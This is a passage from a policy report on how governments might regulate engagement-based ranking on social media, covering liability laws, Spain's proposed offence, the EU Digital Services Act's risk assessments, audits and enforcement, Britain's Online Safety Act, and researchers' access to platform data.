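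American versions of the idea protect a wider group of speakers. A 2021 Texas law tried to make platforms neutral between viewpoints, and a Florida law barred them from removing candidates' posts. In July 2024 the US Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, vacated the judgments on both laws and sent the cases back to the lower courts. Withrow and Weissmann mistakenly write that it vacated the laws themselves. The majority also said that a state cannot correct the balance of views on a platform simply because it prefers a different mix.

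### Liability for what a platform amplifies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Several bills would have removed that protection when an algorithm promotes a post. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act covered posts connected with civil rights violations and international terrorism, and the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act covered posts that cause physical or emotional injury. Moehring and colleagues found in March 2025 that none of these bills had become law, and bills lapse when a Congress ends. In November 2025, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly proposed another, the Algorithm Accountability Act, which concerns foreseeable bodily injury and death.

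Some courts have moved faster than Congress. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's "For You" feed had recommended. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead in August 2024. It relied on *Moody*, decided eight weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court had described the ordering of a feed as a platform's own expression. The judges reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, Section 230 does not cover it, because the law protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech.

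The ruling binds federal courts in only a few states, and it did not decide whether TikTok was to blame. Other appeals courts disagree. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* that recommending terrorist material did not make Facebook its co-creator. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a claim that Facebook's feed had helped radicalise the gunman who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Withrow and Weissmann noted in December 2025 that the Supreme Court had so far declined to address the question directly.

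In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled that a 2014 law, which made platforms liable for users' posts only if they ignored a court order, was partly unconstitutional. Platforms are now presumed responsible for unlawful content that appears in paid advertisements and paid boosts or is spread by bot networks, even if nobody has complained. They can avoid liability by proving that they acted diligently and within a reasonable time. They are also liable for systemic failure to remove the gravest material, which includes crimes against democratic institutions. The presumption does not extend to ordinary recommendations, so the ruling leaves engagement-based ranking mostly unaffected. It would not have solved Romania's problem either, because a video praising a candidate is lawful even when bots spread it.

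Liability rules let officials avoid designing feeds themselves. A company that has to pay for the damage will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own system best. But the cheapest way is often to suppress anything doubtful. Withrow and Weissmann calculate that a platform with 350 million uploads a day and filters that are 99.9 per cent accurate would still make hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily. If each missed post could lead to a lawsuit and each wrongly hidden one costs nothing, the company will set its filters to hide too much. California's SB 771 would have encouraged excessive hiding by presuming that platforms knew what their algorithms delivered whenever a post broke civil rights law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

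Brazil's defence of diligence reduces that pressure, and a rule that excused single mistakes would too. Neither would help with polarization, because a court needs a claimant with an identifiable injury, and nobody can sue over the average voter becoming 2 degrees colder towards the other party.

### Spain's proposed crime

Spain's government plans to make some amplification a criminal offence. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced the plan on 3 February 2026, along with a ban on social media for under-16s and criminal liability for executives (Tar 2026, *Social media platforms to face under-16 ban and criminal liability in Spain*). The governing parties then added the offence to a child protection bill that the government had sent to parliament in March 2025 (Bustamante 2025, *Bill on the protection of minors in digital environments*).

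*La ley que prohibiría las redes sociales a menores de 16 años* (Santos, 2026) describes the amendments most fully. They would make it a crime for a platform to use its algorithms to amplify harmful content, including incitement to suicide or self-harm, child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes and hate crimes. Executives who knew of the effect and did nothing would be criminally responsible, and ignoring an order to remove illegal content would also carry criminal penalties. The bill had not passed by 29 September 2026, when Europa Press's *La ponencia de la ley de menores en entornos digitales* (2026) reported that the drafting committee would continue its work "in the coming weeks".

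Supporters can argue that a company may treat a fine as a business expense, while an executive cannot pass a conviction on to shareholders. But people need to know in advance what counts as a crime, and amplification has no fixed meaning unless the law states what it is compared with. If the final text doesn't specify this, a prosecutor could choose whichever comparison made the platform look worse.

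A knowledge requirement protects executives from punishment for accidents. It also gives them a reason to avoid studying what the feed does to hateful posts, since an internal study could become evidence against whoever commissioned it. Spain could weaken that incentive by making such studies compulsory, as *Better Feeds* proposes for holdout groups.

Hate crime is the only item on Santos's list that bears closely on politics. A feed that rewarded lawful outrage or quietly favoured one party would remain legal. The debate around the bill is still clearly political. ElHuffPost's *El Gobierno tipificará en el Código Penal la 'manipulación de algoritmos'* (2026) names Elon Musk in its headline and quotes the youth minister, Sira Rego, who said that "digital strongmen" could face trial in Spain. Independent prosecutors and a tightly worded offence are especially important when ministers speak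 this way about the owner of a network that carries their opponents' posts.

### Letting rivals rank the posts

Interoperability rules would let other services rank a platform's posts without changing the platform's own formula. The platform would still store the posts and the record of who follows whom, but would have to give independent services access to both. A user could then keep an Instagram account and let a newspaper, a university or a small company order the feed.

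The open network Bluesky already works roughly like this, and Withrow and Weissmann welcome such add-on software, known as middleware, as a way for people to shape their feeds without government help. In the second part of Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Panoptykon asks the EU to require it, mainly through the Digital Markets Act, which already obliges the largest technology companies to open their messaging apps to competitors. The Act required the Commission to review whether to extend that duty to social networks. When Szymielewicz wrote in early 2026, the Commission had consulted on the question but had not published a proposal.

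Szymielewicz suggests two other routes. The Digital Fairness Act could let people use apps of their choice to reach a platform. The Commission could read Article 27 of the DSA broadly, or clarify it in the revision planned for 2027, so that users could also choose outside providers. Utah passed a law in 2025, due to take effect in July 2026, that requires social media companies to let users move and share their data, but it does not require them to open up their ranking.

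The political case for this approach is that no minister or single owner would control what a whole country sees. Szymielewicz adds the practical argument that platforms can fight or evade an order to change their formula for years, while competitors would have every reason to build something better once they had access.

Privacy is the most serious obstacle to letting rivals rank a platform's feeds. A rival that ranks someone's feed needs to see posts by that person's friends, who never agreed to share them with it. In discussing data access for academics, Withrow and Weissmann recall the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook data collected by a researcher was used for political targeting. The same risk applies here, and restricting outside providers to public posts would remove much of it but make their feeds worse on networks built around friends.

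Rivals funded by advertising would have the same reason as Facebook to maximise the time users spend. Most people would probably stay with the default. Those who switched might prefer a more partisan feed, as users who left larger networks for Truth Social did. That would be a real drawback if the aim is less hostility, but a small one if the aim is to stop any one company from swaying the whole public debate.

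### Whether governments should touch ranking at all

Writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Withrow and Weissmann argue that regulating algorithms means regulating speech. A feed has to put something first, and choosing what goes there resembles a newspaper editor's work. In *Moody*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that when platforms order their feeds by their own standards, "they are making expressive choices". Once the state can correct those choices, whoever wins the next election inherits that power.

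Senator Amy Klobuchar's Health Misinformation Act of 2021 would have exposed platforms to liability for health misinformation that their algorithms promoted, and the health secretary would have defined the term. By September 2025 the secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose statements on vaccines Klobuchar was publicly attacking, and the bill would have let him decide what counted as health misinformation.

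Withrow and Weissmann also doubt the benefit of such rules. They cite experiments in which leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election had little effect on polarization, and evidence that television and political elites spread more falsehoods than feeds do. Dissatisfied users can leave, as many left Twitter for Bluesky and Threads.

Their argument is strongest against rules that sort posts by content and much weaker against rules about options, defaults or access. *Moody* expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave, so it does not establish that a platform is engaging in editorial speech whenever it weights posts by how likely users are to reply. Leaving a network is also hard for users whose friends, customers or voters stay behind.

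Szymielewicz has the opposite fear, that doing nothing already gives somebody power over the feed. On 10 September 2025 around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and that night analysts counted about 200,000 online mentions that spread the Russian version of events, including the claim that Ukraine was responsible. Poland's last presidential election was decided by 1.8 percentage points. Szymielewicz argues that a ranking system that rewards emotional reactions gives a hostile state a tool, and that companies decide in private whether to do anything about it. Facebook's emergency measures showed that companies can intervene, so a democracy has to decide whether they do so under public rules or at their own discretion. Szymielewicz concludes that "engagement-based ranking simply has to go" and that safer defaults should replace it.

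The drone episode is strong evidence of an organised campaign, but not that ranking helped it spread. The 200,000 mentions are a count of what people and bots posted, not of what the feed showed. Posts arriving at 200 to 300 a minute would also have filled a chronological feed.

Szymielewicz's legal argument also has a gap. Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that manipulate users, and Szymielewicz suggests that ranking by impulsive clicks may fall under it, but the article excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers. The point about accountability still stands. Withrow and Weissmann fear that officials would control the feed for political ends, while Szymielewicz fears the owners, who can already do so. Both sides would welcome users choosing among competing rankings, but they disagree about whether the law should force platforms to allow it.

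### From the least to the most intrusive rule

A legal order to change a feed intrudes more on free expression the more it shifts decisions from users and platforms to the state, and the more it depends on what posts say.

| Rule | Who decides what users see | Does it depend on content or viewpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Unprofiled feed as an option | The user | No |
| Access for rival ranking services | The user and the chosen service | No |
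| Unprofiled feed or long-term value as the default | The platform, within a legal aim, unless the user switches | No |
| Limits on engagement signals | The platform, with some inputs banned | Not in its wording |
| Mandatory bridging | The platform, by a required formula | Not on topic, but it rewards approval across camps |
| No discrimination between publishers | The platform, subject to review by an authority | Yes, on whether content is journalism |
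| Liability for amplified posts | The platform, under threat of lawsuits | Yes, usually on whether the post is unlawful or harmful |
| Criminal penalties for amplification | The platform, under threat of prosecution | Yes, on listed kinds of harmful content |
| Ordered demotion or promotion | The state, or a body it appoints | Yes, and possibly on viewpoint |

Ordered demotion comes last, below the criminal offence, because it can reach lawful political opinion. A prison sentence is a harsher penalty, but a law that punishes only the amplification of child abuse material gives a government little influence over an election. This order would change if Spain's offence covered vaguely "harmful" speech, or if demotion applied only to posts that a court had found illegal. Access for rivals ranks low on this scale even though it may cost platforms more than any other rule.

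A rule with neutral wording can still favour one side. If one party's supporters reply to angry posts more often than the other's, a cap on the weight of replies will reduce that party's reach. This alone doesn't make the cap illegitimate, since the old weight favoured the same party. But a government that chose the cap after studying which side would lose reach would be regulating viewpoints indirectly.

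Rules that only require platforms to offer an optional feed are the least intrusive, but they reach the fewest people because few users seek one out. Making that feed the default could reach most users, and anyone who disliked it could still switch back.

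## Rules that make platforms assess, reduce and audit their risks

A law that mandates a default feed or bans a ranking signal depends on legislators knowing in advance which design is harmful. The DSA instead requires the largest platforms to assess what harm their own designs may cause, reduce that harm by means they choose, and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. The European Commission can fine a company that does this badly. A regulator worried about the political effects of ranking can use these duties now, without a new law.

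### The yearly cycle

Article 34 requires every very large online platform and search engine to assess once a year the systemic risks that arise from how its service works and how people use it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's well-being. The company must consider how its recommender system affects each of them. It must also assess the risks before launching a feature that could critically change them. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services with these duties.

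Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one option. If a company found that giving posts points for predicted replies was spreading hostility, it could lower the weight, cap it or try something else, as long as it could defend the choice. It would also have to protect freedom of expression. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which includes the national regulators, warns in its second yearly report on systemic risks that the civic discourse group is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant.

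Under Article 37, an independent firm audits the company every year at the company's expense. For each duty, the auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that receives either of the last two opinions has a month to set out what it will change or justify changing nothing.

The company sends its assessment to the Commission and to the regulator in its EU home country. It publishes the assessment later, sometimes much later, together with the audit, and may leave out confidential material. When the first reports came out in November 2024, some companies released that year's assessment and others only the one from 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. Someone who wanted to know how a platform had prepared for an election that year might have found only the previous year's assessment.

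The Commission can follow up with a request for information and then a formal investigation. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 58 requests up to January 2026, of which 15 led to investigations. Most requests concerned Articles 34 and 35, and recommender systems were the next most common subject.

An investigation can lead to a preliminary finding. The company can then read the case file and reply, and the Commission consults the Board. The company can still settle by offering commitments, which the Commission makes binding. TikTok did so in December 2025, when it promised, among other things, to update its public archive of adverts within 24 hours (Pingen, 2026, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). Otherwise the Commission can drop the case or issue a final decision that orders the company to change its practices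 and fines it up to 6 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover.

The DSA sets no deadline for an investigation. The Commission opened one into X in December 2023 and was still widening it more than two years later.

### What platforms report about ranking and elections

Companies mostly attribute election risk to what other people do on their services. In its 2025 assessment, X blamed risks to democracy on misleading information, voter intimidation and hateful groups, all of which come from users. Writing about public security that year, Instagram pointed to foreign influence operations and coordinated networks of fake accounts.

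In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), Liberties and EPD, two European groups that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, examined the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. They found that no company disclosed how much its ranking amplified political posts, how varied the posts its users saw were, or why it had chosen one remedy over another. Meta filed nearly identical reports for Facebook and Instagram, although political influencers matter much more on Instagram. TikTok described its recommender system more clearly than the others did and acknowledged that posts can spread very fast on its platform, but it reported no study of the effect and no unfavourable result. LinkedIn did consider whether its design could make harm worse, and largely concluded that its professional focus prevents this.

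The two groups rated no company above "limited" for anything, on a scale from "very weak" to "very strong". These scores are the opinion of campaigners who want tougher enforcement. Their factual complaint about missing amplification figures is easier to check against the reports. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, similarly found that the 2023 to 2025 reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X often gave no evidence for their claims about risks or remedies.

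One of TikTok's earlier reports spent eight pages on elections and civic discourse, according to EFF, an American digital rights group, but length alone does not make an assessment useful. A better one would compare the posts users see under different rankings. Suppose a platform found that 12 of every 100 posts it showed German users before an election attacked another party's voters, and that the figure would have been 8 if the ranking had given no points for predicted replies. Those points would account for 4 posts in every 100. If halving their weight cut the figure to 10, it would remove 2 of those 4 posts, and anyone could judge whether that was enough.

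TikTok's 2025 report shows how far real assessments are from this, even on mental health, where the Commission has pressed hardest. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that includes excessive use, comparing oneself with others and long runs of similar videos. It rated the risk medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them. The main countermeasure is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos, but TikTok does not state how many in a row it allows. It supported the lower rating with the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals are not evidence of whether the models work, because the models deal with videos that break no rule.

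The reports also leave out much of what worried people in recent elections. Quaritsch's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* compares them with outside observations of the Romanian, German and Polish votes of 2024 and 2025. In all three countries, researchers and campaign groups reported that some candidates reached far more people than others. The platforms responded mainly with measures against fake engagement, which would not help if real users or the ranking formula had caused the gap. The DSA does not require platforms to give candidates balanced reach. But unequal reach has become a more pressing problem since October 2025, when Meta and Google stopped carrying political adverts in the EU, because candidates whom the feed ranks low can no longer pay to be seen there.

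Platforms also face opposite complaints about political content. The association of European fact-checkers told the Board that recommender systems amplify divisive stories. But in the Board's list of risk factors for civic discourse, the entry on recommender systems mentions only the objection of some civil society groups that platforms restrict the visibility of political posts. A company that demotes political content could address the first complaint while causing the second. The Board does not help companies choose, because its report describes what they do without endorsing any of it as good practice.

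On 1 December, while the 2026 reports were still coming out, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed them in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Child safety was the main topic. Most companies now compare their practices with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which they had not done the year before. Companies seem to write more concretely when the Commission has told them what it expects.

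If so, the Commission's election guidelines could do more to reduce political risk than another round of general reports. Quaritsch found that the 2024 version gave no working benchmark for judging whether a measure was adequate. On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision that proposes, among other things, ways to make recommender systems safer and protect candidates (European Commission, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). It took comments until 23 November.

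### What an audit does not test

KPMG compared the audits published in 2025 for 23 services. On the Article 35 duty to reduce risks, auditors gave 30 per cent of the services a positive opinion, 43 per cent a positive opinion with comments and 9 per cent a negative opinion. They reached no conclusion on the other 17 per cent. KPMG explains that auditors could not judge several social media platforms on Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating them.

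The overall verdicts are even less useful as a guide to ranking. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative verdict overall, although only 6 per cent of the opinions on individual duties were negative. X received nothing worse than "positive with comments" on any duty, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because so many Commission investigations were open. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The duty that companies failed most often was to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they had reported, which has nothing to do with feeds.

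Auditors found no failures in 2025 on Articles 27 and 38, the rules that deal specifically with recommender systems. A year earlier, between 13 and 25 per cent of opinions were negative, depending on the provision. But these articles only require a platform to describe the main factors in its ranking and to offer a version without profiling, so passing the audit means that the description and the option exist. KPMG adds that many platforms still explain too little about how they weight the factors.

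An auditor has to decide whether the company met its legal duties, and can do that from documents, interviews and checks on internal procedures, without showing users a different feed and measuring whether they feel colder towards their political opponents afterwards. A court should therefore not treat the audit result as evidence that a ranking is harmful or harmless.

Auditors can still challenge a company's reasoning when they have specific guidance to judge it against. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. An auditor who doubted a platform's account of its election feed would have much vaguer guidance to cite.

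### The Commission's record on ranking

In 2026 the Commission took at least five steps that concern how platforms recommend posts:

| Date | Service | Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | X | Wider investigation | How X manages the risks of its recommender system |
| 6 February | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations |
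| July | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Minors' accounts, including recommending their videos to strangers |
| July | Instagram and Facebook | Finding of a breach | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations |
| 6 November | TikTok | Preliminary finding | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the "For You" feed |

The X inquiry is the broadest of these because it covers the whole recommender system. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced it alongside a separate investigation of Grok, X's AI chatbot. The Grok investigation covers, among other things, whether X made the compulsory extra assessment before it added Grok's functions to the platform.

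The February case went furthest towards redesign. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored obvious signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission wanted TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender system. In July, the Commission added that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through "For You", which had been allowed for 16- and 17-year-olds. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported that month that the Commission had also found Instagram and Facebook in breach over addictive features.

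The November finding concerns the order and repetition of posts more directly. The more someone interacts with videos on topics such as sadness or body image, the more of them the feed shows, and the European Commission considers this harmful to minors and vulnerable adults. Isola stresses that the harm can build up even if every video complies with TikTok's rules. TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

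All four findings concern minors, mental health or compulsive use. When Quaritsch wrote, in the winter of 2025–26, the Commission had not published any decision on elections or civic discourse, and none of its findings on ranking between then and early December 2026 deals with either subject. Its latest preliminary finding against Meta, on 3 December, concerns scam adverts. The two known fines, €120 million for X in December 2025 and a later €550 million for the online marketplace AliExpress, did not concern ranking. The investigations that touch on politics remain unresolved, including the Romanian case against TikTok, one into whether Community Notes is an adequate defence against manipulation on X, and one into how visible Facebook and Instagram make political content.

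Mental health was an easier subject for the Commission to start with than politics. Few people defend showing a depressed teenager more videos about despair, and an order to stop does not help any political party. A similar finding on politics would expose the Commission to accusations of taking sides, which American Republicans already make.

The reasoning in the November case could still apply to political harms. If a series of individually lawful videos can harm mental health, a series of individually lawful attacks on one party's voters might harm civic discourse. The Commission would have to show that a diligent company would have foreseen this harm, and it would have to give more weight to free expression because the posts would be political speech.

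### Britain's narrower duty

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also makes companies assess their own risks, but it covers far fewer political harms. Companies must estimate how likely their users are to come across illegal content, taking into account their algorithms and how quickly posts can spread, and must then reduce that risk. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the maximum fine for a large company is higher than under the DSA.

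Services must give priority to certain crimes, including foreign interference, such as when someone acting for a foreign state uses deception to influence a British election. A platform whose feed could carry such a campaign to millions of people must take that into account. If Russia did run accounts for Georgescu, as the Romanian intelligence reports implied, a similar operation in Britain could fall under this duty, whereas a local businessman simply paying influencers would be a matter for electoral law.

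The Act mostly does not cover a feed that rewards lawful insults between party supporters. An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest platforms address some content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped that part in November 2022 after critics warned that it would lead to censorship. The Act as passed instead requires the largest services to give adults tools to filter out certain kinds of content, such as racist abuse, and to take the importance of free political debate into account when they moderate posts.

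The British approach gives companies a clearer test, because a court can decide what is a crime, and it leaves officials little room to judge the tone of political argument. But an owner who secretly boosted one party would probably not breach any duty under the Act. Britain also does not require yearly audits, although Ofcom can demand information and have an outside expert examine a service.

### Whether platforms mark their own work

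Under the DSA, the company decides how serious each risk is, chooses the remedy, reports on whether it worked and pays the auditor. ECNL asks whether the assessments are just "tick-box exercises", and Liberties and EPD fear that they are becoming a "compliance ritual". The duties also give a company a reason not to search thoroughly for harm, as Spain's proposed crime would.

Defenders of the system can answer that the written assessments give the regulator evidence it can use. Tech Policy Press calls them rare documents in which companies publicly confront the risks their services pose to society. TikTok's risk reports were part of the evidence in the February case. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) observed that Meta had identified the risk of scam adverts, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged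 through Meta's first four annual reports. Reporting a risk year after year makes it hard for a company to argue that it didn't know about it.

A platform can also breach the rules by leaving a risk out of its assessment. The Commission faulted TikTok for ignoring night-time use without having to prove that the company had made any particular teenager ill. Similarly, it could ask X how many hostile political posts its feed shows when the ranking gives posts points for replies and when it doesn't. The Commission could demand the results if X had measured this, and X's risk assessment would look careless if it hadn't.

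This works only if the Commission asks. Quaritsch notes that American companies have less reason to cooperate while the Trump administration threatens trade retaliation over fines, and urges the Commission not to let that delay enforcement. Proof that a company never examined its reply weight justifies ordering it to run the comparison, but an order to change the weight needs evidence of its effects, which an empty report doesn't provide.

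Liberties and EPD want the Commission to set a core list of figures that every platform must publish, including amplification rates for civic content. A table showing how much the feed amplifies each party, compared with a stated alternative, would let readers draw their own conclusions. An official polarization score would be more politically contentious, because the Commission would first have to decide how much disagreement is healthy.

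## Getting the data that a case against a ranking system needs

Comparing a feed that gives posts points for predicted replies with one that doesn't requires knowing which posts the feed showed and which it could have shown instead. Platforms hold much of this information, but researchers usually get only public posts and the number of views, likes and replies each received.

| Data | What it helps to establish | What outsiders usually get |
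|---|---|---|
| Log of every post shown to each user, with its position and the time | Who saw what | Total views of public posts |
| Posts the system considered for a user but did not show | What a different ranking would have shown | Nothing |
| Predicted reactions and their weights | Why a post ranked where it did | On X, the weights without the predictions; elsewhere, a general description |
| Results of the platform's own experiments | Whether a change in ranking changed what users did | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
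| Dated record of changes to the formula | Which formula was running on a given day | Code releases on X, occasional announcements elsewhere |
| Labels that demote or hide posts | Whether low reach came from the score or from moderation | Very little |

Two posts can have the same view count even if ranking affected them very differently. Suppose two campaign videos each have 100,000 views. In a chronological feed, the first, seen mostly by the candidate's followers, would have had 95,000 views, and the second, seen mostly by strangers, would have had 10,000. Ranking therefore amplified the second video tenfold and hardly affected the first. To work out the chronological figures, a researcher needs to know who follows the candidate, when those people opened the app and which other posts were competing for their attention.

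The platform's own experiments may be the most valuable item in the table. A company that has tried a lower reply weight on a random sample of users has direct evidence of what an order to lower it would do. But if the company recorded only clicks and time spent, the experiment cannot show whether users became less hostile to their political opponents.

### The end of the free tools

Even public posts have become harder to collect. Researchers used to rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request thousands of posts at once. Twitter, now X, withdrew free API access for academics in 2023. Its free API then allowed 1,500 posts a month, and the tier that gave researchers a workable amount cost $5,000 a month. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers widely used to follow public posts on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social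 Media Data Access*).

Neither of the closed tools showed what had appeared in any particular person's feed, so their data could not have established whether ranking caused a harm. But outsiders could use them to notice that a candidate's posts were suddenly spreading, without asking the company's permission for each project.

### Public data and the case against X

Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the DSA has required very large online platforms to give researchers the data publicly accessible on their services without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and use it to study systemic risks in the EU.

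X is the first company that the European Commission has fined for obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three grounds: a misleading "verified" badge, a poor public archive of adverts, and obstacles to researchers. The third accounted for €40 million of the fine.

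Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a redacted copy of the decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it. They said they had obtained the decision by subpoena and called it a secret censorship decision. The part on research contains little to support that label. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that this part concerns posts that anyone can see and that X was already selling.

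In the first months after the duty took effect, X had no dedicated procedure for researchers, only its commercial API and an email address that it did not publicise. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X approved no application before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8 per cent of applications by May 2024. Marsh and Seiling quote an acceptance rate of 4.7 per cent for that month, and the slight mismatch may come from different counts. X had three employees assessing applications, all part-time. They often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

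X refused some people access to data only because they lived outside the EU. It also argued that research had to be directly and exclusively about systemic risks in the EU, and about X's own systems rather than what bad actors did with them. Under that reading, a study of one foreign network's posts about elections in ten countries would not qualify, even if several of the countries were EU members. The Commission decided that research on how people use a platform qualifies, and that it may cover other countries where this helps to explain a risk in the EU. It also decided that platforms may not charge for this access or require researchers to belong to an institution.

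The few successful applicants could collect one million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme. A study of an election could exceed that cap. If 1,500 candidates each posted ten times a day, they would produce 450,000 posts in a month, and an average of two replies to each would add 900,000. The Commission found the cap too low but did not find that the six-month limit broke the law.

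X's terms of service also banned scraping, which means using a program to copy what appears on public pages. The Commission considers such independent collection necessary for research into how X's recommender system works, and it ruled that a contract may not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. They don't have to ask for permission first, although X may block a scraper until its owner proves eligibility.

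The other two grounds for the fine also affect political research. X gives more prominence to replies from paying "verified" subscribers, which the Commission described as a way to "pay for reach". The Commission also found that X had built a wait of three minutes and 20 seconds into every report from its advert archive, even an empty one. When a French research institute searched the archive for adverts shown to a sample of French users, it found only 58 per cent of them. Anyone using the archive to trace hidden election spending would have missed many of the adverts.

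On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access to its data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised faster screening of applications, free access to public data, and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. A month earlier, the European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit its own changes, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so it is too early to know whether researchers' access has improved. Even if X complied fully, researchers would get public posts but not logs of what each user saw.

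The Commission also acted against larger platforms, preliminarily finding in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta, for Facebook and Instagram, had made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. Researchers can get poor data even from a platform that approves most applications. According to March 2026 notes on Snurblog, a media researcher's blog, TikTok approved about three quarters of applications and X rejected about the same share. But *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) calls TikTok's research API incomplete and buggy.

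Neither the Meta nor the TikTok case appears to have led to a final decision. When the Commission reviewed its enforcement on public data in May 2026, it mentioned a fine for X and commitments from AliExpress but no outcome for Meta or TikTok.

### Non-public data and the Irish regulator

The logs, predictions and experiments that a case needs fall under Article 40(4), which gives vetted researchers access to non-public data. Researchers have been able to apply only since 28 October 2025, when the European Commission opened an online portal. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure. Researchers can request, for example, individual histories of what users saw and reacted to, the data used to personalise recommendations, results of A/B tests (in which a company gives two groups of users different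 versions of a feature), and records of changes to moderation systems. In principle, this covers most of what the table lists.

Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it omits. They apply either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. The headquarters regulator makes the decision in either case, and the researcher's own regulator can only give an opinion. For most large social networks, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, the headquarters regulator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers must submit a separate application for each platform.

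Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to keep the data secure. They must show that they need both the data and the time period requested, and that they will use the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must also show that they will publish the results free of charge. If the same data is available elsewhere, they must explain why that source is inadequate.

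The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and may take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a legal demand that sets the form of access and its start and end dates. For sensitive data, the regulator can insist on a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not remove it. The platform must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data, and must not restrict which standard analysis tools researchers use.

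A platform can ask the regulator to amend the request on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform has 15 days to ask, and the regulator has 15 days to answer. If the platform still disagrees, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may refuse mediation, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court at any point.

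If each took its full time, the decision, the amendment and the mediation would together take about 33 weeks before any lawsuit. Romania's run-off was due two weeks after the first round. Vetted access can therefore help explain an election afterwards or prepare for the next one, but it cannot help a court that has to rule while the votes are being counted.

### The first applications

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened. With a colleague, they wanted to study how paid influencers and live-streaming had promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 election, which the Commission was also investigating. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not deliver reliably, and for non-public material such as user-reported content and moderators' internal guidelines.

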